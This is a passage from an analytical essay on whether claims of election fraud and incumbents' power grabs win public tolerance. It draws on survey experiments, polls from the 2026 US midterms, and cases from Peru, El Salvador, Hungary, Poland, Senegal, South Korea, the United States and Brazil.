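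The fact-checks did little to restore confidence. Among Republicans, it was 0.18 SD lower after the four fraud tweets, whether or not fact-checks followed them. In Mexico, by contrast, a nonpartisan rebuttal repaired the damage from the president's attacks. The American fact-checks came from the Associated Press, PBS and the New York Times, and Berlinski and colleagues suggest that conservative outlets or Republican officials might have been more convincing.

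*Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, by Clayton, Davis and colleagues, tested repeated exposure to Trump's attacks on the 2020 election. The researchers surveyed the same people four times between 7 and 24 October 2020, and 2,151 of them took part in the main experiment. In the second and third surveys, each participant read 20 of Trump's tweets. Ten were harmless and the same for everyone. The other ten varied, and for a third of participants they attacked the integrity of elections.

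The attacks lowered trust in elections by 0.24 SD among participants who approved of Trump and raised it by 0.11 SD among those who didn't. About 32 percent of participants approved of him, so the two changes almost exactly cancelled out (0.32 × 0.24 ≈ 0.077 and 0.68 × 0.11 ≈ 0.075), and the attacks had no effect on average. A poll that reported only the national average would not have shown either effect of the tweets.

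Trump's supporters also came to believe more strongly that elections were rigged against them, by 0.43 points on a six-point scale after the first batch of tweets and by 0.24 points on average over the three later surveys. By October 2020 most of them must have heard such claims many times, so the experiment measured only the added effect of a few more.

Justwan and Williamson (2022), in *Trump and Trust*, surveyed 991 people on 7 November 2020, four days after the election, when Trump was refusing to concede. Half read a Fox News story from that August in which he accused the Democrats of trying to steal the election through postal voting, and the rest read a story about a mysterious stone slab. Among Republicans, the chance of agreeing that their own vote had been counted fairly was 80.0 percent after the fraud story, compared with 88.4 percent after the slab story. The fraud story didn't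 change this belief among Democrats and independents.

### Distrust of elections and support for democracy

All three experiments also included questions about democracy in general, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Trust in elections | Support for democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Berlinski and colleagues, after the 2018 midterms | Down 0.15 to 0.17 SD overall | No measurable change |
| Clayton and colleagues, October 2020 | Down 0.24 SD among Trump's supporters | No measurable change |
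| Justwan and Williamson, November 2020 | Down 8.4 percentage points among Republicans | Down 4.2 percentage points overall |

Berlinski and colleagues asked participants whether it would be good to have army rule, or a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with Congress and elections. The fraud tweets had almost no effect on the answers, and the sample was large enough to make an effect much larger than 0.11 standard deviations unlikely. Clayton and colleagues used similar questions and found no change, even among Trump's supporters, whose trust in elections had fallen.

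Justwan and Williamson's study is the exception. Among people who had read about fraud, the share who agreed that democracy is better than any other form of government fell from 89.9 to 85.7 percent. The share who thought elections make the government pay a great deal of attention to the people fell from 49.6 to 40.6 percent. But both shares fell about as much among Democrats as among Republicans, and few Democrats can have believed that their own party was stealing the election. Justwan and Williamson suspect that Democrats lost some faith in the system because they saw Trump's accusations as an attempt to undermine the result, which would mean that part of the fall reflects alarm about Trump.

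Support for democracy usually survives fraud claims, but a voter who believes that the other party stole an election can want the result thrown out because she values fair elections. She would answer questions about army rule and strong leaders as she did before, yet she would tolerate reversing the result. General questions about democracy are therefore a poor way to find out whether fraud claims make people more tolerant of undemocratic acts.

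Clayton and colleagues came closer by asking whether accepting election losses peacefully is an important part of democracy. Agreement fell among Trump's supporters after the first batch of tweets, but not measurably in later surveys. Berlinski and colleagues cite an experiment by Albertson and Guiler in which participants became less willing to accept the outcome of the 2016 election after being told that experts considered it vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. Together with Craig and Gainous's result on postponement, this suggests that fraud claims can reduce people's willingness to accept an election even when their general support for democracy does not fall. None of the experiments here asked people to judge an incumbent who was actually rejecting a vote count.

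### American polls before the 2026 midterms

Trump returned to the presidency in 2025 and kept claiming that election fraud was widespread. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, he said that "we shouldn't even have an election" and that he should have sent the National Guard to seize voting machines after his defeat in 2020. These statements gave pollsters reason to ask about acts that had once seemed far-fetched.

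In States United's *Survey* (2026), which the advocacy group ran with the polling company YouGov in February, 72 percent of 1,570 adults disagreed that Trump should be able to cancel the midterms by executive order, and 7 percent agreed. Majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents were opposed. Opposition to an order to hold the midterms again was slightly lower, at 60 percent, with 13 percent in favour.

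A poll the following month seemed to suggest the opposite. *Americans are split on wanting the National Guard to monitor voting* (Parks, 2026) reported that 46 percent of adults supported having the National Guard, a military reserve force, monitor polling places. About three in four Republicans supported the idea, and about three in four Democrats opposed it. Federal law bars the federal government from sending soldiers to polling places.

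But people could support the Guard's presence without wanting Trump to interfere in the election. State governors can legally use the Guard to help with elections, and many already do so for cybersecurity. The United States was at war with Iran, and someone had recently attempted a bombing in New York. Michael Morley, an election law expert, told Parks that many people might be thinking about terrorism. Some respondents may therefore have pictured guards protecting voters from a bomb, while others pictured soldiers seizing ballots.

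By the autumn, polls seemed to give conflicting results on whether Republicans expected fraud. In a YouGov poll from 23 to 26 October, about two-thirds of Republicans expected fraud to decide which party would control Congress (*Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud*, 2026). Days earlier, YouGov had surveyed 806 voters for *If You Can Keep It*, a newsletter from the campaign group Protect Democracy. Raderstorf and Kaplan (2026) concluded from that survey, in *NEW POLL*, that Trump had failed to convince even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent or that federal intervention might be justified. They estimated that about one in five voters held firmly to election denial.

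Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If about 320 of the 806 voters were Republicans, the margin of error for them would be roughly six percentage points. The difference in question wording is a more plausible explanation. A person can expect enough fraud in a few tight races to tip a close fight for Congress without thinking the whole election will be a sham. Suspicion could also be common even if "not even a plurality" of Republicans expected a fraudulent election. For example, 40 percent might expect one, 42 percent might not, and 18 percent might be unsure. Many of the unsure might say yes if asked instead whether decisive fraud was at least somewhat likely. Wording can explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

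Other polls from 2026 show how much the answers depend on the question. In April, The Star's *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) reported the share of people worried about fraudulent postal ballots. The radio station KNSI published a comparison of polls, including one about widespread fraud. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) covered confidence in local elections, and *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, covered confidence in the national count.

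| Opinion | Share of Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about fraudulent postal or absentee ballots | 83% | The Star |
| Expect enough fraud to determine control of Congress | About 67% | YouGov |
| See widespread fraud and irregularities in US elections | 54% | KNSI |
| Confident that votes nationwide will be counted as intended | 58% | Bright Line Watch |
| Confident that their local government will run fair elections | 70% | Marist Poll |

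People need very little suspicion to say they are worried, which helps explain why the first figure is so high. Suspicion also varies by location. CBS News found in March that Republicans who believed fraud was widespread placed it mainly in cities and Democratic-run areas, while most Republicans were confident that their own vote would be counted correctly. A campaign can therefore more easily make people distrust distant elections than the ones they vote in.

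Wording also affects opinions about remedies. YouGov (2026) found in February that few Americans backed Trump's suggestion to "nationalize" elections, yet CBS News found that most Republicans wanted more federal oversight of how their states run elections. In 2021, when a Democrat was president, the parties' positions on oversight were reversed. Many people seem to judge federal control of elections by who would exercise it, much as other voters excused acts by their own party that they condemned when the rival party committed them.

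Republicans' suspicion of fraud grew during Trump's second term. Bright Line Watch found that in February 2025, 50 percent of them thought American elections were free of pervasive fraud, but by July 2026 only 25 percent did. Trump's claims may not explain this, since Republican confidence in the vote count was not measurably different before and after a national address he gave on 16 July. The drop may also reflect Democrats' improved chances of winning Congress, because people tend to distrust elections that they expect to lose. Confidence among Democrats rose over the same months.

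Between September 2025 and July 2026, the share of Republicans who approved of redrawing electoral districts mid-decade to help one party fell from 52 to 34 percent. If belief in fraud made people more tolerant of bending the rules in general, that share should have risen. Republicans had watched Democratic states retaliate with new maps, which may have put them off, and redrawing districts is a much milder act than cancelling an election. Even so, this decline and the rise in suspicion of fraud show that such suspicion can spread without making people more tolerant of other undemocratic acts.

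Many Republicans were worried about political pressure on election officials as well as fraud. In a Gallup survey, 66 percent were concerned about officials mishandling ballots, and 56 percent about political leaders pressuring officials to change the outcome. These figures add up to 122 percent, so at least 22 percent of Republicans had both worries. Some may have been thinking of Democratic leaders, but an incumbent who cited fraud as a reason to overturn a result would still have to reassure these voters that he wasn't pressuring officials himself.

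### The midterms and their aftermath

The elections went ahead on 3 November. Democrats won the House by 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026). The federal interference at polling places that many Democrats and independents had feared didn't happen.

A week before the midterms, Trump said he would respect the results "if they're honest elections", and on election night he told Fox News that he would accept them. On 9 November he asked online whether anybody believed the election had been honest, and blamed large batches of early votes and the voting machines, according to Schneid's *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (2026). AFP's *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat* (2026) notes that he did not identify the machines or any evidence of improper ballots.

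Other Republicans mostly didn't follow him. The party's best-known losing candidates conceded, and most election deniers who ran for offices that oversee statewide elections lost. The day after the vote, an Arizona county official told his fellow Republicans that election denial had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026).

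In Colorado, Republican representatives in six counties refused to sign the certification of the results. This didn't affect the outcome, because state law requires only a majority of each county's canvass board, the small committee that checks the count, to sign. The secretary of state certified the statewide results on 27 November. One of them, David Brown of Boulder County, complained that the board couldn't check signatures or software, but said he wasn't claiming to have evidence of wrongdoing. In Jefferson County, the clerk reported that neither party had questioned the legitimacy of the outcome.

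These refusals look more like a losing party's protests than an incumbent's attempts to reverse results, but they show why the rules for certifying elections matter. If Colorado had required unanimous signatures, six people could have held up the results without convincing any voters.

NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results, but most GOP voters doubt they were fair* (2026) describes a University of California San Diego poll in which fewer than half of Republican voters called the midterms free and fair. In the same poll, 52 percent trusted that votes had been counted accurately, down from more than 80 percent after Trump won in 2024. Voters usually become less trusting when their party loses, but Thad Kousser, who co-directs the university's election centre, told NPR that a healthy swing would be about 10 points instead of 30.

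Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* covers a survey that began the day after Trump's post. Thirty-six percent of likely voters, including most Republicans, thought cheating had probably affected the outcome. This can be consistent with 52 percent of Republicans trusting the count, because officials can accurately count a ballot cast by someone with no right to vote. The survey's timing doesn't show that the post changed anyone's mind, since two-thirds of Republicans had expected decisive fraud before any results were known.

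Republicans were much less suspicious of the national count in 2026 than in 2020, when only 22 percent were confident in it and Trump's refusal to accept defeat led up to the attack on the Capitol. His brief acceptance of the 2026 results may have helped, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because he wasn't on the ballot that year and the 2020 and 2026 figures come from different universities' polls.

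The midterms also provide no evidence of how Americans would have reacted to a cancelled election, because Trump never ordered one cancelled. Public hostility to the idea may have been one reason. Another may have been that the states run American elections, which leaves a president few ways to stop them.

### From suspecting fraud to accepting a cancelled election

Far more Republicans believe in fraud than would accept a cancelled election. Only 7 percent of adults in the States United survey thought Trump should be able to cancel the midterms. If Republicans, including people who lean Republican, make up about 40 percent of adults, then at most 18 percent of Republicans agreed (7 divided by 40, assuming everyone who agreed was a Republican). The same calculation gives a maximum of about 33 percent for repeating the elections. Both figures are well below the two-thirds of Republicans who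 said in October that they expected decisive fraud.

A person can believe in fraud and still think that cancelling or reversing the election is the wrong response. In a hypothetical example, a voter thinks that letting a stolen result stand would do 6 points of damage to the country and that throwing out an honest one would do 10. She thinks a thorough recount supervised by a judge would do 1 point of damage and correct any theft. The table gives the damage she expects from each response.

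| Chance that fraud decided the election | Accept the result | Recount | Throw out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 9 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 1 | 3 |

If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of fraud, she accepts the result, though she might still tell a pollster that she is worried about fraud. At 70 percent, she would rather throw out the result than let it stand, but she prefers a recount to either. She would choose throwing out the result over a recount only if she were more than 90 percent sure of fraud.

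If she stops trusting the judge and no longer has a recount she believes in, a 70 percent chance of fraud is enough for her to support reversing the result. An incumbent might therefore achieve more by discrediting the courts and election officials than by making more fraud claims to people who already believe them. The experiments on López Obrador's attacks on Mexico's election agency suggest that this can work, but they didn't test whether people who lose confidence in an agency will accept a reversed result.

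The description of the act matters too, and probably explains much of the difference between 52 percent in 2017 and 7 percent in 2026. Malka and Lelkes's figure covers only Republicans, who were asked about a temporary delay with a stated purpose, just after a series of questions about fraud. States United asked all adults whether the president should have the power to cancel an election outright. The two figures therefore don't show that tolerance collapsed over nine years. An incumbent would describe a delay much as Malka and Lelkes did, while the opposition would describe it much as States United did. Neither survey randomly assigned respondents to one description or the other. Doing so would have shown how much support an incumbent could gain by getting his version heard first.

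## When publics accepted power grabs and when they resisted

Most of the surveys so far asked about invented leaders or about things Donald Trump had only talked of doing. In several countries, an incumbent has actually attempted a power grab, and pollsters could ask the public about it soon afterwards. These cases can't isolate a cause as an experiment can, but they include things experiments leave out, such as soldiers and crowds.

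### Peru and El Salvador, where most people approved

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed many judges and prosecutors. The army backed him and sent tanks through the streets. Political scientists call this a self-coup, because the person seizing power already holds office. Peru had just been through hyperinflation and was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. Fujimori said he needed a free hand to deal with the economy and the guerrillas.

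Eighty percent of Peruvians approved of Fujimori's 1992 coup, according to Torres (2012), in *Popularidad del autogolpe*. Later polls showed that they had approved on the understanding that the measure was temporary and that an election for a constituent assembly would follow at once, as it did. The Los Angeles Times article *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993) described a newly elected Congress that did Fujimori's bidding and put his approval ratings above 60 percent.

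Many politicians resisted the 1992 coup in Peru. They swore in a rival president, Máximo San Román, with the support of former president Fernando Belaúnde. The novelist Mario Vargas Llosa called for a civil uprising. But neither the army nor most of the public supported San Román, according to Wikipedia's *1992 Peruvian coup d'état*.

Fujimori's popularity can't fully explain why people accepted the coup, because he gained much of it afterwards. His approval rose from a little over half of Peruvians in March 1992 to about 80 percent in April. Something similar happened in 2019, when President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress during a dispute over corruption. Andina's *Peru*, a state news agency report, put support for his decision at 84 percent, and his approval rose from 40 to 75 percent within a month. Peruvians despised their legislators in both years, and a president could become more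 popular by getting rid of them.

Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress under certain conditions, and the Constitutional Tribunal later upheld Vizcarra's decision to do so. Fujimori had no such authority. The public backed both men by similar margins, so high approval doesn't show whether people recognised the act as undemocratic and wanted it anyway, or saw nothing undemocratic in it.

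Twenty years after Peru's 1992 self-coup, 47 percent of Peruvians still called it necessary, but only 37 percent said they would approve of it if they were back in 1992. Torres suspects that many of its defenders wrongly credit it with ending hyperinflation or terrorism. He writes that the government had beaten hyperinflation in 1990 with the support of the elected Congress, and that a covert police operation captured the Shining Path's leaders without help from Vladimiro Montesinos, the coup's architect.

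In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele was already extremely popular when a newly elected Legislative Assembly first met on 1 May 2021. That day, the Assembly dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber and replaced them with people loyal to Bukele. Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* that 64 of the 84 deputies voted for the removals, including members of three smaller parties.

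The Assembly claimed that the judges had abused their power when they reviewed the government's COVID-19 decrees. Bukele's party, which had campaigned on a promise of "house cleaning", also said that voters had given it a mandate to remove officials appointed by the previous Assembly. I-CONnect's *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador* describes both arguments. When foreign governments objected, Bukele posted or reposted 310 tweets in 24 hours, according to LatinNews' *Bukele steers El Salvador towards dictatorship*.

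Two weeks later, interviewers from a Salvadoran university visited 1,275 people at home. In *La población salvadoreña evalúa el segundo año de Gobierno*, Andrade (2021) reports that 69.3 percent agreed with the decision to replace the judges and 26 percent disagreed. The question described the new judges as people closer to the president, a wording unflattering to the government.

In the survey, 91.3 percent of Salvadorans agreed that everybody, including the president, must obey the Constitutional Chamber's rulings. Since 69.3 percent agreed with removing the judges, at least 60 percent must have supported both this democratic principle and the removal. Many may have seen no conflict, because 60.8 percent expected the new judges to rule independently of the president.

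Two other pairs of questions in the survey show how much Bukele's name changed the answers.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Authorities may publicly disparage a citizen who criticises the government | 34.7% |
| Bukele has publicly criticised people and organisations who disagreed with him | 60.5% |
| A popular official may hire inexperienced friends and relatives | 22.2% |
| Bukele has given friends and relatives important government posts | 44.2% |

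The questions in each pair aren't worded identically. For example, the general question about hiring mentions inexperience, but the question about Bukele doesn't. Both gaps still exceed 20 percentage points, and they resemble Krishnarajan's finding that people excuse politicians they agree with for conduct they would condemn in others.

In September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid, and he won easily in 2024. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits and run-off elections, lengthened the term from five to six years and brought the next presidential election forward to 2027. It ratified the package without debate, according to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025), and FIDH's *The collapse of democracy in El Salvador* (2025) reports a vote of 57 to 3.

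Salvadorans are less enthusiastic about these changes than about Bukele. In a January 2026 poll of 1,200 adults, 55.7 percent supported unlimited re-election, 22.8 percent wanted restrictions such as a ban on consecutive terms, and 12.1 percent opposed re-election in any form (El Salvador in English's *Public Opinion in El Salvador Signals Broad Support for Presidential Continuity* (2026)). Bukele's approval has stayed between 80 and 90 percent throughout his presidency and was recently 88.1 percent (Muth's *Latest poll results in El Salvador* (2026)). Roughly a quarter of Salvadorans, and perhaps more, therefore approve of him without supporting unlimited re-election.

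Salvadoran voters have few alternatives to Bukele's party. Ahead of the election on 28 February 2027, 55.1 percent of poll respondents named it as their choice and 41.2 percent named no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). That leaves less than 4 percent for all the other parties combined.

### Hungary and Poland, where voters waited years

In 2010, after a severe financial crisis in Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without the opposition. In 2011 the government lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out many senior ones. The European Union's highest court ruled against this in 2012. A year later, Fidesz lifted the retirement age for Constitutional Court judges so that five of its preferred judges could stay, according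 to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

Fidesz presented its constitutional changes as a final break with communism that voters had given it a mandate to make. It turned the public broadcaster into a government mouthpiece, and in 2018 owners friendly to the party merged hundreds of private outlets into one foundation. Fidesz changed the courts through a long series of technical laws, so no single poll shows what Hungarians thought of those changes. The party won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

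Viktor Orbán's ruling party, Fidesz, lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 53.6 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8 percent, according to the nearly complete count in RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. Tisza took 138 of the 199 seats, and Orbán conceded that night. Turnout reached a record 79.5 percent. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, calls the vote a plebiscite on Orbán's system of power and finds that turnout rose most in constituencies where Tisza expected to do well.

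The result doesn't prove that Hungarians had stopped tolerating captured courts. The economy was weak, corruption scandals had hurt Fidesz, and voters had a new kind of challenger. Magyar had belonged to Fidesz and led a centre-right party, so a conservative could vote for him without giving up much else. In a survey DW reported before the election, 47 percent of Hungarians distrusted Orbán and 32 percent distrusted Magyar.

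In the scoring model, Boris, at position 8 on taxes, stayed with the court-packing incumbent because the challenger was far away at 3. If a new challenger stands at 5, Boris scores him −9 and the incumbent −13, so he switches even though he is no stricter about courts than before. Frederiksen's English experiment found no such effect from adding a moderate third party, but Tisza replaced the main rival, so Hungarians could support it without risking a split in the opposition vote.

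Tisza then began removing office-holders itself. In July 2026 its two-thirds majority passed a constitutional amendment that ended the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok. The amendment also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four, including the court's president. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, notes that about 70 percent of Hungarians supported Sulyok's removal, and that the government used methods similar to those critics had long condemned Fidesz for using.

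Whether this counts as an undemocratic act is disputed. Several of the changes reduce the new government's power. For example, Constitutional Court judges can again elect their own president, and the court can again review laws on public finances. But the government gave the public only five days to comment on the draft, and changed the constitution instead of using the existing impeachment procedure, which the Constitutional Court would have conducted. Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to repair the damage but objects to these methods. A Venice Commission delegation heard Fidesz's complaints in October, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026).

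In Poland, the Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 with less than 38 percent of the vote. There was no economic crisis. The new government refused to seat three properly elected judges of the Constitutional Tribunal and installed its own nominees. It later gave politicians control over the body that selects judges. The government said it was removing the last traces of communist influence. It also took over public television, but a large private broadcaster, TVN, remained independent and critical.

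Large protests in July 2017 led President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, to veto two of its three new court laws, but he signed revised versions a few months later. Law and Justice increased its vote to almost 44 percent in 2019, after introducing popular family benefits, and lost its majority in 2023, when turnout was about 74 percent. Voters in both countries re-elected a government that had captured courts, and later voted it out. No one can say how many of them voted either way because of the courts.

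### Senegal and South Korea, where the act collapsed

On 3 February 2024, hours before campaigning for Senegal's presidential election was due to begin, President Macky Sall called off the vote. He was near the end of his second term and had promised not to seek a third. Sall cited a dispute between parliament and the Constitutional Council over which candidates could run, including allegations that some of the council's judges were corrupt. Two days later, police removed opposition deputies from parliament, and the remaining members moved the election from 25 February to 15 December.

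The party of one excluded candidate supported the delay, but most of the opposition, many civic groups and some of Sall's own allies did not. Protests broke out, at least three people died, and the authorities cut mobile internet access. On 15 February the Constitutional Council ruled the postponement illegal, and Sall said he would comply. On 24 March voters elected an opposition candidate, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, who had left prison ten days earlier. Senegal restricts the publication of opinion polls around elections, so the protests are better evidence of the public mood than any survey.

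South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was far weaker when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Gallup Korea had put his approval at 19 percent the week before. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea, but no attack or disaster had taken place. His decree banned political activity and placed the media under military control.

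Broadcasts continued anyway on television and phones. Crowds gathered outside the Assembly, some legislators climbed its fence to get past the police, and soldiers who entered the building mostly avoided force. The leader of Yoon's party opposed the decree, and 18 of its legislators joined the opposition in a 190 to 0 vote to lift it. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

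Gallup Korea found that 75 percent of South Koreans supported impeaching Yoon in the second week of December, but only 57 percent did by the middle of January. His supporters had begun to rally round him, and many repeated his claims that hackers or the opposition had compromised earlier elections. Most people had condemned martial law at once, but supporters of Yoon's party became more forgiving as the shock wore off and they heard their own side defend it.

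### The United States and Brazil, where defeated presidents tried to stay

After Trump lost the 2020 election, he pressed state officials, members of Congress and his vice president, Mike Pence, to overturn the result. In a recorded call, he asked Georgia's Republican secretary of state to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. He justified these efforts with the fraud claims discussed in the previous section. On 6 January 2021, his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was confirming the result. His approval rating before the election had been in the mid-forties.

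A YouGov poll on 6 January 2021 found that 71 percent of voters opposed the storming of the Capitol and 21 percent supported it. Among Republicans, 45 percent supported it and 43 percent opposed it. Judges, several of whom Trump had appointed, rejected about sixty lawsuits over the 2020 election, and Georgia's officials and Vice President Pence refused to help him overturn the result. After the attack, 147 Republican members of Congress still voted to reject some of the results. Voters elected Trump again in 2024.

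Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, lost the October 2022 election by less than two percentage points. Just under 40 percent of Brazilians rated his government as good or excellent. He had claimed for more than a year that the country's electronic voting machines were unreliable. The speaker of the lower house, an ally, recognised the result on election night, but Bolsonaro's party asked the electoral court to discard votes from many of the machines. The court refused and fined the party. Bolsonaro also discussed emergency measures with military commanders, but the heads of the army and air force wouldn't take part.

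On 8 January 2023, a week after Bolsonaro's term ended, his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Datafolha found that 93 percent of Brazilians condemned the attack, but in an AtlasIntel survey about 37 percent supported military intervention to annul the election. People can condemn a riot and still favour its aim, so the figures on the two attacks understate tolerance for overturning an election. In 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for attempting a coup.

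### What separated acceptance from resistance

| Case | Leader's standing | Justification | Leader's own side | Opinion of the act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Just over half approved | Economic crisis, terrorism | Army loyal | 80% approved | Stood |
| El Salvador, 2021 | 80–90% approved | Judges blocked pandemic measures | United | 69% agreed | Stood |
| Hungary, from 2010 | Won 53% of vote | Break with communism | United | No single act to poll | Stood until 2026 |
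| Poland, from 2015 | Won 38% of vote | Communist influence | President vetoed two laws | No single act to poll | Largely stood; party lost power in 2023 |
| Senegal, 2024 | Leaving office | Dispute over candidates | Some allies objected | Protests, no poll | Reversed in 12 days |
| South Korea, 2024 | 19% approved | "Anti-state forces" | Split | 75% backed impeachment | Reversed in six hours |
| United States, 2020–21 | Mid-forties | Fraud | Split | 71% opposed Capitol attack | Failed |
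| Brazil, 2022–23 | Just under 40% | Voting machines | Commanders split | 93% condemned attack | Failed |

None of the power grabs that succeeded took away the next election. Fujimori promised one quickly, and Law and Justice, Bukele and Orbán kept holding them. Sall, Trump and Bolsonaro each interfered with an election that people expected to count, and all three failed. This fits the Mexican experiment, in which voters under threat gave up other protections more readily than free elections. Yoon didn't call off an election, but he sent troops into an elected legislature and, unlike Fujimori, didn't offer a new vote.

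The power grabs that publics accepted also tended to target institutions people already disliked. In May 2021, 79 percent of Salvadorans rated the outgoing Assembly's work as bad or very bad. That Assembly had appointed many of the dismissed officials. Peruvians had a similarly low opinion of their Congress, as did Hungarians of President Sulyok. A leader who attacks an unpopular institution may need to do little persuading.

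Leaders failed when people on their own side refused to help. Yoon lost the support of 18 of his party's legislators, Bolsonaro lost that of two military commanders, and Trump couldn't persuade Pence or the officials in Georgia. Fujimori kept the army's support and succeeded. But politicians and officers watch public opinion. Yoon's colleagues might have hesitated longer if his approval had been 60 percent instead of 19, so elite unity and public tolerance can't be treated as separate causes.

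The speed and visibility of a power grab are poor guides to whether the public resisted. South Korea supports Fearon's point that an obvious violation helps citizens coordinate, but Fujimori's tanks were equally obvious and few people protested. Control of the media doesn't predict resistance well either. Orbán had more of it than any of the other leaders when he lost, while Bukele won most people over in a country that still had independent newspapers and television.

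Eight cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Five features with two values each can combine in 32 ways, so eight countries cover at most a quarter of the combinations. The cases are also famous examples rather than a random sample. Incumbents who expect public support are more likely to go ahead, while those who drop a plan because they expect an uproar leave no case to study. This selection alone would make popular leaders look unusually successful.

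Fear may also have affected what people told pollsters. Soldiers were on the streets when pollsters first questioned Peruvians. In El Salvador, fear probably wasn't decisive in 2021, since most people openly objected to Bukele's appointment of friends and relatives. It may have had more effect on recent polls there, because the government has jailed tens of thousands of people under a state of emergency that began in March 2022.

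People also adjust their survey answers to fit the winner. Shortly after Hungary's 2026 election, 59 percent of respondents said they had voted for Tisza (Telex's *66-25* (2026)). The party won 53.6 percent of the vote on a turnout of about 80 percent, so about 43 percent of eligible voters had actually voted for it. Some of the approval that polls record after a successful power grab may also come from people adjusting their answers in this way.

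### Whether persuasion came first

If messages create tolerance for undemocratic acts, the messages should come first, and tolerance should be greater where people receive more of them. El Salvador seems at first to fit this pattern. In May 2021, 56 percent of Salvadorans said they always followed what Bukele published about his government, and 58 percent of those who followed it at all trusted it a lot. Andrade found that the people who trusted Bukele most and felt closest to him were the least critical of acts that weakened democracy. Before it removed the judges, his party had also promised to clean house.

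But Bukele was already popular, and people who like a president will read more of his posts and believe them. Between January and May 2021, the government also delivered food parcels to 93 percent of those surveyed, and about three-quarters felt somewhat or very much better off because of the government's work. A single survey can't separate the effect of the posts from that of the parcels.

Security gains came too late to fully explain why Salvadorans accepted Bukele's first power grab. The mass arrests began ten months after the judges' removal. In 2021, 72 percent of Salvadorans thought crime had fallen, but 12.3 percent named fighting crime as the government's main achievement, while 22.6 percent named its handling of the pandemic. By June 2026, 77.4 percent named security as the best thing happening in the country, according to UCA's *Encuesta de evaluación del séptimo año de gobierno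 de Nayib Bukele* (2026). Bukele remained popular, and the public remained tolerant of his power grabs, even though the reasons for his popularity had changed.

Improved safety probably made people more willing to let Bukele stay in office. Salvadorans who agreed with his running again said in November 2023 that their reasons included public security, social change and not wanting to return to the two parties that had governed before (El Salvador in English's *Polls Show Strong Citizen Support for President Bukele’s Reelection in El Salvador* (2025)). Nearly 70 percent agreed with his running, but a similar share had accepted the removal of the judges in 2021, so the extra security doesn't seem to have raised tolerance much above its already high level.

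Persuasion most clearly came before the attempted power grab in the United States and Brazil. Both presidents claimed fraud long before they lost, and large minorities came to believe them and to favour drastic remedies. However, most of the believers already supported the president, and polls can't show how many would have rejected a defeat without being told to. In South Korea, by contrast, Yoon's party colleagues and supporters defended him mainly after he declared martial law, and opposition to impeachment grew among people who had partisan reasons to want him back.

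Hungary shows that control of information is not always enough to keep a party in power. Fidesz dominated broadcasting for over a decade and still lost the election by almost 16 points. Within days, nearly 55 percent of Hungarians agreed with Magyar that senior office-holders should resign, and 31 percent disagreed (Telex's *More than half of Hungarians agree with Magyar's call for resignations* (2026)). Magyar had a far smaller media apparatus than Orbán, but he had just won and his target was unpopular. His appeal may well have persuaded some people, but anger at the old system had been building for years.

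In these countries, the public usually liked the leader or despised the institution under attack before hearing the justification. Earlier messages could still have made the leader popular or the institution hated, but the polls rarely go back far enough to test that.

### When the public punishes the people who object

People judge those who resist a power grab as well as the incumbent. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a public that overlooks rule-breaking and resents the conflict that follows when somebody confronts it. If the opposition boycotts parliament over a packed court, for example, such people blame the boycott for the conflict.

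In the model, everyone follows one of three strategies. Defenders protect democratic institutions, disruptors break the rules, and non-punishers penalise defenders but not disruptors. People can switch strategies, and a strategy becomes more common when it brings more support or access to office. Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if only those two groups existed, and asks whether adding non-punishers can allow rule-breaking to persist.

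It can do so in two ways. In the first, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle. Once defenders have driven out disruptors, vigilance starts to look like needless quarrelling, so non-punishers replace defenders. With few defenders left, disruptors return. These swings grow wider if the product of the three rates at which losing strategies shrink exceeds the product of the three rates at which winning strategies grow.

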